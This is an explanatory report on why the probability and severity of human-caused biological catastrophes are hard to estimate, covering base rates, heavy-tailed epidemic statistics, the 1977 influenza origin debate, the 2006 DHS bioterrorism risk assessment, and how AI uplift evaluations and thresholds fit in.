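# Why the risk of catastrophic biological events is hard to quantify, and how AI evaluations are designed around that

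## What does a risk estimate for a biological catastrophe consist of?

A catastrophic biological event is a human-caused outbreak or attack that kills a very large number of people. It can begin with a terrorist, a state weapons programme or a laboratory accident. Governments have tried to estimate the chance of such an event since at least the 2000s, as part of their planning against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have faced the related question of how much their products change that chance. Specialists do not generally agree on the answer to either question.

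People disagree about the risk partly because they use the same name for different questions. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) use "biorisk" to cover any biological event that harms the health of humans, animals or the environment. That category includes both a sick herd and a pandemic, so no single number can describe it.

### The parts of an estimate

Risk analysts usually start from the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which is based on three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? A risk is the set of answers, written as triplets (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage.

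Much of the work in estimating the risk of a biological catastrophe is describing the scenario. The description must specify the event, the minimum death toll, the period, the kind of actor, and the condition, which in the AI debate means with or without a particular system. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, specifies all five. The event is an epidemic from a transmissible pathogen that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, and the probability is per year. The actor is a "lone wolf", defined as one person or a group of up to five who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. The condition is either the baseline or a hypothetical future in which AI systems have passed two specified tests of how much they help would-be attackers, and nobody has added safeguards. Righetti's central estimates are 0.15% a year at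 the baseline and 1.0% a year in the AI condition.

The estimated probability of a catastrophe depends on how much harm an event must cause to count as one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the cut-off in two laws on advanced AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Many more events could meet that definition than could kill 10,000 people. Raising the cut-off from 10,000 deaths to 100,000 can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged, because any attack that kills 100,000 people has also killed 10,000. Two experts who answer 0.1% and 1% may therefore hold identical views but have different death tolls in mind.

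The period matters just as much. If the rate is constant and the years are independent, a 1.0% chance of an event each year means a 9.6% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.99^10). At 0.15% a year, the ten-year figure is about 1.5%. A constant rate is a doubtful assumption if the technology changes within the decade. In the 2005 Lugar survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That figure doesn't necessarily contradict Righetti's baseline, which covers only one kind of attack, by one kind of person, in one year.

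That restriction to lone wolves excludes state programmes. It also excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, because too many people worked on the effort. Righetti therefore suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of the stated ability.

The condition is the part of an estimate that is easiest to leave vague. "With AI" could mean a system behind a company's controls or one that anybody can download and alter. Anterola and colleagues represent this difference in access with a multiplier. It equals 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, falls below 1 when the developer restricts access, and can exceed 1 when the developer releases the system's internal parameters. "Without AI" also needs a date. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compares its models with the tools available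 in 2021, and a comparison with the tools of 2026 would measure a different change.

### Probability, severity and expected loss

Suppose a country faces two possible outbreaks. Outbreak A has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people. Outbreak B has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill a million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the expected loss, which is measured in damage per unit of time (TU Delft, *Definition of Risk*). Both outbreaks have an expected loss of 100 deaths a year, although in any given year each would kill either no one or far more than 100 people.

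Kaplan and Garrick call the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They prefer to keep the whole curve, which gives the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. If A and B are independent, the curve for the invented country gives about a 1.01% chance per year of 10,000 deaths or more and a 0.01% chance of a million or more. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an expected loss is useful to someone who cares about averages but is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes. Catastrophes are extremes, so anyone who reports only the expected loss leaves out what a cautious government most wants to know.

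Expected loss is still the handiest way to see where an AI system might enter. Anterola and colleagues write it, for each route to an attack, as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The harm AI adds is this product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all routes. AI could raise any of the factors by leading more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making a successful attempt deadlier. Righetti estimates that AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are long-run averages, because nearly every year would have no such epidemic and the rare one that occurred would kill 2.5 million people on the central estimate.

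Figures of this type are easy to misread when one part is missing. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) compares each scenario with and without AI. In a notional example, a successful attack kills 100,000 people, and the expected loss is 500 deaths without a chatbot and 1,700 with one. These numbers are not directly comparable with Righetti's because the scenario starts with somebody already making the attempt and names no period, so they are losses per attempt. Converting them to yearly figures would require knowing how many people try each year. Walsh also took the chance of success from the scores experts gave to written answers in an OpenAI experiment, and a good written plan does not guarantee a successful attack.

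Severity is also hard to estimate. Walsh points out that the toll depends on vaccines and antibiotics, policy, whether people change their behaviour, and even the weather, so nobody can determine it from a pathogen's properties alone.

### Chance and ignorance

Paté-Cornell uses a die to explain two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, but the next throw is still unpredictable. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, or chance. If the die may be loaded, the thrower does not know the probabilities either, and this is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. More throws reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

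Righetti's baseline contains both kinds of uncertainty. Even if the true rate were exactly 0.15% a year, whether an attack came next year or in a thousand years would still depend on chance. The rate itself is also uncertain. Righetti's 90% credible interval, the range that an estimator believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value, runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a seventyfold spread that comes entirely from ignorance about the rate.

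Uncertainty this large also raises the expected number of deaths. Righetti's estimate of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of simulated results whose 90% range runs from 146 to 35,000. Because the range is so lopsided, the average is well above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve (one that is symmetrical when plotted on a scale of powers of ten), the average is about four times the median, or some 8,000 deaths a year. Greater uncertainty about the upper end of the range makes the average depend more on it. An official who wants to minimise expected deaths should use the average.

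Kaplan and Garrick argue that a probability can be meaningful even for an event with little history. They distinguish frequency, which one measures by repeating a trial, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. Suppose someone blindfolded is about to draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence that person has that the number will be 632 or lower, whether the probability is about coupons or a war. On this view, probabilities are needed precisely when data are lacking. The argument soundly establishes what the number means, but not that it is accurate, and for a rare event there may be no series of later cases to check it against.

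Two honest people can therefore give different probabilities for the same event if they know different things. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Estimates of the risk from biological weapons can differ for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that relevant data is often classified, particularly on the use of AI by states, so an intelligence agency and an AI company may start from very different knowledge.

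Analysts also don't know every scenario that belongs on the list. Kaplan and Garrick add an entry for all the scenarios nobody has thought of and give it its own probability. An estimate that covers only one scenario, as Righetti's does by design, has no such entry.

### Why biology comes first

Every safety framework that the leading AI developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives severity as its main reason for concern, since the effects of an attack with a virus could spread far beyond the initial target. Walsh notes that an infectious agent, unlike a chemical, multiplies in the people it reaches and passes to others, so the amount released doesn't limit how many people are harmed. Anthropic adds that cheaper materials and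 equipment have weakened barriers that used to protect the public without deliberate effort.

The argument from spread applies only to transmissible agents. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, for example, were a biological attack but not an epidemic by Righetti's definition. The argument also doesn't show that an attack is likely. Anthropic places biological risk among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and says its staff debate how large the risk is, and even whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

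Outbreaks also differ in how they start, and the cause determines what an estimator has to count. Natural outbreaks, such as bird flu, depend on contact between people, animals and microbes. Accidents depend on how much laboratories work with dangerous agents and how safely they do it. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union is a known case, and some researchers suspect that the 1977 influenza was another. A deliberate release depends on somebody wanting to cause it, and that person can react to defences. Righetti classes theft as a way of obtaining a pathogen, after which the harm may be deliberate or accidental.

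### Who needs the number

Biodefence planners were earlier users of these risk estimates. The US Department of Homeland Security produced a bioterrorism risk assessment in the 2000s, and the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed it in 2008. Planners have to divide a limited budget among threats, and ranking the threats helps a lot with that. The ranking stays the same even if an error inflates the estimate for every threat by the same factor.

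AI developers instead need to estimate how much a single product changes the risk. In 2023, many of them committed to testing their models' biological capabilities, and an executive order from President Biden told the Defense Department to study how AI could increase biological risk. Peppin and colleagues report the same concern at the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and in the work of the new government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Anthropic has since let both institutes test models before release.

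These bodies mostly produce capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or help people do. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, such a test describes a hazard, or source of danger, while risk also includes the likelihood that the danger turns into harm. Many evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the system than with a stated alternative such as the internet. Because the real task would be dangerous and possibly illegal, researchers often substitute a similar but harmless one. They can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice affects how large it seems. Increases in the success rate from 1% to 11% and from 50% to 60% are both ten percentage points, but the ratios are 11 and 1.2.

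Developers then set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to added safeguards or restrictions. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that somebody will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds and had defined unacceptable systems by capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one developer's thresholds, including one for help with biological weapons, and found no probabilities attached to them. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no amount.

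### Two gaps

One difficulty is estimating a baseline risk from the available evidence. Analysts of cybercrime can count breaches and observe which attacks succeed. In biology, Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so an estimator has to judge how a hypothetical attacker would fare. They wrote out the formula for expected harm but declined to assign values for biology to the number of attempts or the harm per success, because the evidence was too thin.

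The other gap is between a test score and a change in that risk. Suppose a study found that an AI system let an extra ten in every hundred science graduates complete a difficult laboratory task. Righetti asks how much more likely a major epidemic would then become. The answer can't be worked out from the study alone. Peppin and colleagues stress that information is only one step, and that later steps require materials, skill and a working laboratory. In 2024 they knew of no experiment that connected AI help with information to those later steps. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named further obstacles to estimating the risk, including uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on knowledge in laboratory work.

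Closing the second gap would still leave the first. Suppose an evaluator proved that a system multiplies the yearly chance of an attack by ten. That chance would rise from 0.02% to 0.2% at the bottom of Righetti's baseline range, and from 1.4% to 14% at the top.

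## What can past attacks, accidents and epidemics tell us about the odds?

The simplest way to estimate the chance of an event is to count how often it has happened before, which gives its base rate. This works well for house fires, because thousands happen every year, but badly for catastrophic biological events. Leaving aside COVID-19, whose origin is still in dispute, the number of human-caused epidemics since 1945 with more than 100,000 deaths is either zero or one, depending on how one classifies an influenza epidemic in 1977.

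### Attacks, leaks and weapons programmes

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological attacks killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, while its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Specialists disagree about why the biological work failed. The failure is reassuring if such work is too hard even for rich groups, but if Aum's members were simply bad at it, we can't infer much about what an abler group would manage.

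The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. American investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. But he died before any trial, and Righetti describes him only as a suspect. The 1979 leak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted a military cause only in 1992.

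The Soviet and American state programmes were far larger than anything a terrorist group has attempted. Righetti gives spending estimates of $35 billion for the Soviet programme and $700 million for the American one. Iraq's programme cost about $80 million and South Africa's about $30 million, compared with about $60 million for Aum's. State programmes have caused few known deaths since 1945, though Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. The worst use was earlier, when the Japanese army spread disease in China during the 1930s and 1940s. Estimates of the deaths, which historians dispute, run to several hundred thousand. A count that starts in 1945 therefore leaves out the one weapons programme that may have killed more than 100,000 people.

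### The influenza of 1977

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread worldwide, twenty years after H1N1 had vanished from the human population. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) compares a surface protein of the 1977 virus with versions from the 1940s and 1950s and finds them almost identical. Influenza viruses change steadily as they pass from person to person, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for two decades should have looked different. Rozo and Gronvall conclude that the epidemic was probably not natural.

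Rozo and Gronvall consider three explanations. They think the first, a deliberate release, is unlikely, and experts don't believe that the Soviet biological weapons programme seriously pursued influenza. A release is still possible, since the programme employed tens of thousands of scientists and the virus mostly infected people of military age or younger.

Most recent writers favor a laboratory accident as the explanation. The World Health Organization dismissed that explanation at the time, after the Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for years. Rozo and Gronvall object that the virus appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time, which doesn't fit a single leak.

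The 1977 H1N1 influenza epidemic may have started with a vaccine trial that went wrong. Soviet researchers had given live, weakened influenza vaccines to almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973, and a swine influenza scare in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. Many of the 1977 samples also had a trait that usually comes from laboratory handling. A former head of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences later attributed the epidemic to trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus.

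Other writers differ in how certain they are about the cause. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental laboratory release as established. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* leaves open whether the cause was a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* calls the laboratory theories unconfirmed.

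The death toll is just as uncertain. *Novel swine-origin influenza A virus in humans* (Michaelis, Doerr and Cinatl, 2009) lists a single estimate of 0.7 million deaths for 1977 to 1979, although it gives ranges for the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Rozo and Gronvall cite a mortality rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, taken from a study of American deaths, which is slightly lower than the 6 per 100,000 of ordinary seasonal influenza. In a world population of about 4.2 billion, 5 per 100,000 would be roughly 210,000 deaths.

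Either total is above 100,000, but the number of additional deaths may be a better measure. According to Our World in Data, seasonal influenza caused between 294,000 and 518,000 respiratory deaths a year from 2002 to 2011. The 1977 virus circulated alongside an older strain that was already killing people every winter, and some of the people the 1977 virus killed might have died of influenza anyway. The number of additional deaths could be well below 700,000 and perhaps below 100,000.

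So the count is one if "human-caused" includes vaccine trials and every death from the virus counts. It is zero if only attacks count, unless the release was deliberate. It is also zero if only laboratory accidents count and Rozo and Gronvall are right that no such accident has yet led to a global epidemic.

### What zero events prove

Suppose that catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance that n years pass without one is then e^(−rn). If r were 10% a year, 80 clean years would be a fluke of about 1 in 3,000, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. To find where the evidence gives out, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of just 5%:

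e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

With no catastrophe in the 80 years since the Second World War, the upper bound on the rate is about 3.7% a year, or one catastrophe every 27 years. Lowering that bound to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The record gives no lower bound above zero, since a true rate of zero would also produce no events.

The 95% confidence attached to this bound means that any rate above 3.7% would produce 80 years without an event less than one time in twenty. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3.7%. Calculating that chance would also require a judgment, made before looking at the record, about how likely different rates were.

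Laplace's rule of succession is an old way to estimate the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. It starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 80 years without an event, it gives a chance of 1 in 82, or 1.2%, for the next year. Another standard starting assumption gives about 0.6% from the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption.

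If 1977 counts as an event, the upper bound rises from 3.7% to 5.9%, Laplace's rule gives 2.4%, and the simplest estimate, events divided by years, rises from zero to 1.25%. All three results are much higher than Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year for an epidemic caused by a lone wolf, although that baseline covers a narrower kind of event.

The record also does little to narrow Righetti's range. The probability of 80 years without such an event would be 98% if the true rate were 0.02% a year, the bottom of the range, and 33% if it were 1.4%, the top. The record is about three times as likely at the lower rate, which is weak evidence for choosing between rates that differ by a factor of seventy.

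Waiting for more data won't help much either. If AI systems raised the rate to Righetti's 1.0% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no such epidemic in the next ten years. A decade without one would therefore be poor evidence that the systems were safe, or of which forecasters had been right.

### Why the rate is not constant

The calculation assumes that 1950 and 2025 were equally dangerous, which is doubtful if only because technology has changed. Righetti reports that the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult, which also discourages people from trying. Better laboratory tools may have made it easier, though many experts still consider it very difficult. If only the last 20 years resemble the present, the calculation should include only those years, which raises the upper bound to 15%.

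Intent also changes. The Soviet state that employed all those weapons scientists no longer exists, and a new group with Aum's ambitions could form at any time. These changes don't follow a steady trend that an analyst could project.

The harm from an accident depends partly on when it happens, because defences change over time. These include vaccines, treatments, disease surveillance and immunity from earlier infections. The 1977 influenza mainly affected people aged 26 or younger, because older people had been exposed to the virus before 1957. If the same virus had escaped from a freezer in 1956, when it was still circulating, hardly anyone would have noticed.

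Even natural epidemics do not arrive at a steady rate. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600 and found that the number per year varied ninefold. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would recur every 91 years on average under the conditions around 1918, but every 400 years under today's. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the average would fall from 400 years to 127. When they assumed a constant rate, they got 235 years for every period.

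### Secrecy and failed plots

The count is also unreliable. Governments conceal accidents and weapons work, as the Soviet Union did over Sverdlovsk. Rozo and Gronvall describe a Soviet factory that made influenza vaccine above ground while scientists studied plague in guarded rooms below. The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident in 1977 based on assurances from the laboratories that would have been responsible.

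Political interests also affect how people later explain an outbreak. Rozo and Gronvall collected 41 publications that gave a cause for the 1977 epidemic and found that the laboratory-accident explanation had become more common over time, particularly once scientists began arguing over whether to ban risky influenza research. Mistakes can also add false cases. In 2009, rumours spread that a new influenza pandemic had come from a laboratory, but researchers soon discredited them.

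Investigators study some outbreaks much more closely than others. In early 1978, 76% of the cadets at the US Air Force Academy fell ill within nine days, and investigators could find no link to any other outbreak. Rozo and Gronvall suspect that military academies documented their cases better than civilian colleges did. A small release in a place with few laboratories might be recorded only as a seasonal rise in illness.

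Failed plots are also hard to account for. An analyst who counts only catastrophes gives no weight to Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts are some of the best evidence that people with money and staff have wanted to cause one. Counting attempts includes Aum but misses most plotters who gave up early or whom the police quietly stopped. Analysts calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success. If half of all attempts stay hidden, they will underestimate the number of attempts and, because the hidden ones mostly failed, overestimate the chance of success. These errors could partly cancel, but nobody can check because nobody knows how many attempts are hidden.

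### Choosing what to count

Every base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as comparable. The analyst could choose only attacks, all human-caused epidemics, or epidemics of every origin. For the last of these, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Of those that began between 1945 and 2020, four killed more than 100,000 people each: the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19. The list does not include the 1977 influenza.

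| Reference class | Events | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths since 1945 | 0 in 80 years | below 3.7% (95% bound) |
| Human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths since 1945, counting 1977 | 1 in 80 years | about 1.3%; below 5.9% (95% bound) |
| Epidemics of any origin with more than 100,000 deaths, from Cirillo and Taleb's list | 4 in 75 years | about 5% |
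| Epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza, from Marani and colleagues | estimated from a model | 0.25% today |

The range from 0.25% to 5% comes entirely from how the class of events is defined. A narrow class resembles the feared event more closely but may contain no cases, and widening it adds data about events with different causes. The four large epidemics since 1945, for example, show that a new outbreak can still kill more than 100,000 people, but they help little in estimating how often somebody will start one on purpose. Analysts have to judge how much resemblance to give up for more data, because no statistical rule settles it.

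Righetti borrows reference classes from other fields for the steps that have no precedent in biology. Other modellers have tried to avoid choosing a reference class by estimating the chance of a laboratory accident one step at a time, but their answers also differ widely.

### Why a few epidemics dominate the average

Even if we knew the yearly rate exactly, we wouldn't know how many people would die. The average death toll of past epidemics is a poor guide because a single very large epidemic can raise it greatly. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, the median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average is 4.9 million. Averages are more reliable for quantities that vary less, such as height. The average height of 72 adults barely changes if one of them leaves the room, because no adult is ten times as tall as another.

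The Black Death, at 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39% of all deaths in the list. Together with the sixth-century Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza, it accounts for 74%. Without the Black Death, the average falls from 4.9 million to 3.0 million. Historians' estimates of its toll range from 75 million to 200 million, and using the high estimate instead of the low one raises the average by 1.7 million.

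A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are rare, but much less rare than on a bell curve. The heaviest tails follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α) once x is large. The smaller the exponent α, the more slowly that chance shrinks. Events at least ten times as large are a hundred times less likely if α is 2, but only about five times less likely if α is 0.71.

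Each tenfold step up in size multiplies the harm by ten. If the chance falls by a factor of only five, each step contributes twice as much to the average as the one before. The sum grows without limit, so the mathematical average is infinite. The average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

Cirillo and Taleb found this pattern in the deaths from past epidemics. One of their tests divides the largest death toll by the total deaths from all epidemics so far. If the average is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as more epidemics are added, but in their data it did not. They also fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated a tail parameter, 1/α, of 1.62, which makes α about 0.62.

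No disease can kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb transform the data to make the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020, the upper limit. This gives a finite average of about 7 million deaths per epidemic. That is over 40% higher than the plain average, because a record of 72 events probably doesn't contain the worst that could happen.

They also checked whether poor historical data could explain the result. They changed every toll at random by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the list, and deleted between one and seven epidemics in 10,000 more. The tail parameter stayed above 1. However, a 20% change is small for ancient plagues, since estimates of the Black Death's toll differ by far more.

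Marani and colleagues also found a power-law tail, using different data. They studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them, and measured intensity (deaths per year divided by the world's population) instead of total deaths. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. The tail's exponent was 0.71, and the tail kept its shape when they altered each recorded intensity by up to 50%.

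The short list of human-caused events shows the same imbalance. If the 1977 flu is included at 700,000 deaths, its toll is about ten thousand times that of Sverdlovsk and the anthrax letters combined. Any average for human-caused outbreaks since 1945 therefore depends almost entirely on that one disputed case.

### Objections to extending the tail

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that a log-normal distribution fits them just as well. A log-normal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its average is finite. Corral drew 72 artificial epidemics from such a distribution, and the same tests gave almost the same results as for the real epidemics, including the ratio that does not shrink. For the distribution Corral used, the ratio would eventually shrink with more events, but 72 are too few to show it.

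Corral also found that the power law fits the data as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The estimated exponent keeps rising as the cut-off rises, whereas under a true power law it would be stable. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data could make the estimated average finite. Their tail parameter has a standard error of 0.52, so its true value could be below 1, which would mean a finite average.

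The objection is sound, and the data do not prove that the average is infinite. But the average is still hard to use. With Corral's fitted values, the average of the log-normal is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average of the actual list. More than half of that comes from hypothetical epidemics that would kill more people than are now alive. Excluding them leaves about 11 million. Reasonable methods applied to the same 72 epidemics therefore give averages of 5, 7 and 11 million, and the differences come almost entirely from outcomes that nobody has observed.

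A second objection is that the data are old. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, because they wanted to study how diseases behave without medical intervention. They then applied the resulting curve to the present. Medicine could make extreme epidemics less likely today, while air travel and larger cities could make them more likely. The response to an epidemic also affects the estimates. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 recurs every 59 years on average. Without restrictions, which reduced deaths perhaps by a factor of eight, COVID-19 would have been as intense as an epidemic that recurs every 209 years.

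Old records are also uneven. Only 12 of Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics began before 1500, although that period makes up more than three quarters of the time span. Chroniclers recorded the Black Death but left out many smaller outbreaks, which inflates the average death toll. Some of the most recent death tolls are too low because those epidemics had not ended when the list was compiled in April 2020. The list puts COVID-19 deaths at 133,500, but Marani and colleagues used a figure of 3.5 million the next year.

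It is also unclear why epidemic deaths should follow a power law. Cirillo and Taleb set that question aside, and Marani and colleagues say that nobody has yet explored whether standard models of contagion can produce the pattern they found. Engineers are more confident extending a curve beyond their data when they understand the process behind it. This curve only describes past epidemics, so extending it to epidemics larger than the Black Death is a guess.

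The odds of human-caused events are even harder to estimate because nearly all the data concern natural ones. Someone who releases a pathogen may have chosen it for its effects, which could make severe outcomes more common than in nature, or may bungle the release so that the pathogen doesn't spread. Righetti's central estimate is that a deliberate epidemic would kill 2.5 million people once it takes hold, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. That central estimate is about 30 times the median death toll on Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics, but five epidemics on the list killed more than 10 million people. If more than one in twenty deliberate epidemics would kill that many, Righetti's figures for expected deaths are too low.

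## Why have step-by-step models of bioterrorism given such different answers?

When a type of catastrophe is too rare to count, an analyst can split it into steps, estimate the chance of each step and multiply. There may be past cases of individual steps even if the whole sequence has never happened. Engineers have used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, on nuclear power stations since the 1970s. In biology, it has produced very different answers. In one dispute over influenza experiments, the two sides' estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million.

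### How the method works for machines

An engineer's event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building leaks in one out of ten such failures. The chance of the whole sequence is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million per year. The total risk of a leak is the sum of the chances of every branch that ends in one.

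Modelers have to estimate each step's probability given the steps before it. If two backup pumps each fail one time in 100, an engineer who treats them as independent will expect both to fail one time in 10,000. But if both pumps run on the same power supply, and that supply fails one time in 1,000, the true figure is about 11 in 10,000. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima caused this kind of failure when it flooded most of the plant's emergency generators at once.

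The method suits reactors because pumps and valves have failed often enough for engineers to know their failure rates. Those failures aren't deliberate, whereas a terrorist might time an attack to do the most harm. If a government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, an attacker can switch to another, so the defence changes the probabilities in the tree.

### The 2006 assessment

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The department hired Battelle, a research contractor, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment covered 28 agents. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes them as 27 natural pathogens and one engineered pathogen.

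Battelle borrowed the event tree from reactor safety. It called the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward" in briefing slides that DHS (2008) later attached to a reply to its critics. However, Battelle dropped the fault tree, which engineers use to calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A terrorist plot has no parts with known failure rates, so dozens of specialists in biological weapons supplied the probabilities instead.

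The tree began with a group's decision to attack, followed by its choice of target and agent, the release, and the medical response. Other computer models estimated the deaths, illnesses and economic losses at the end of each branch. The department used the results to sort the agents into risk categories.

At the department's request, a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the method. In its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, the committee unanimously advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

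### An attacker's choice is not a dice roll

The committee objected mainly that the experts had given probabilities for terrorists' decisions as they might for an earthquake. It argued that the analysis should calculate the chance that an intelligent adversary takes a particular course, because that chance depends on what the adversary wants and which defences the adversary can see.

Parnell and four other committee members made the same argument in their commentary. To see how much it can matter, suppose a group can use agent X or agent Y, and experts think X is the more likely choice because it is more familiar.

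| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' probability that the group chooses it | 90% | 10% |
| Expected deaths if the group uses it | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths per attack, treating the choice as chance | 900 | 500 |
| Expected deaths per attack, if the group picks the deadlier agent | 0 | 5,000 |

Modeling the group's choice as random puts X at the top of the ranking. If the group knows the death tolls and wants to kill as many people as possible, Y is the only threat that matters.

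The error grows when officials use the ranking to plan a defence. Suppose they buy a vaccine that reduces the death toll of an attack with X to 200. In the chance model, expected deaths per attack fall from 1,400 to 680, so the vaccine looks like an excellent purchase, but it saves nobody if the group was always going to choose Y.

Parnell and colleagues also use the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an analogy. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities both to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying the two probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a tiny number, and officials would have dismissed the threat. This is a weaker objection than the ranking error in the table. Any fully specified plot is improbable because there are so many possible plots, but the total risk over all of them can still be large.

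### More detail than the data could support

For contagious diseases, the department used a standard epidemic model that moves people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. The modeller has to supply the rates of movement between groups, and the department's version needed many of these rates. The National Research Council found that the existing data did not support that level of detail for any pathogen on the list. Doctors had seen very few human cases of some of these diseases. Parnell and colleagues write that the missing data forced the modellers to make broad assumptions, which gave the results an illusion of precision.

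The committee also found needless complexity in the event tree. The department asked experts for a distribution of possible probabilities for each step, instead of a single probability. If an expert thinks the chance of a step is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 30%, for example, 20% is enough to calculate an average result. The committee recommended using single probabilities, so that the model would need less data and run faster, although readers would no longer see how unsure the experts were.

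The tree's sixteenth stage covered the possibility that the same group would attack again. The committee said the department had miscalculated the expected number of attacks and misrepresented the combined harm from several attacks. It thought that correcting the mathematics wouldn't fix the stage, because the country would change so much after a first attack that none of the original probabilities would still apply. It advised removing the stage.

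Other complaints were more practical. The software was slow and couldn't be run without its creators on hand, so an official couldn't quickly test a new assumption. The department also reported only relative scores, which the committee objected to separately.

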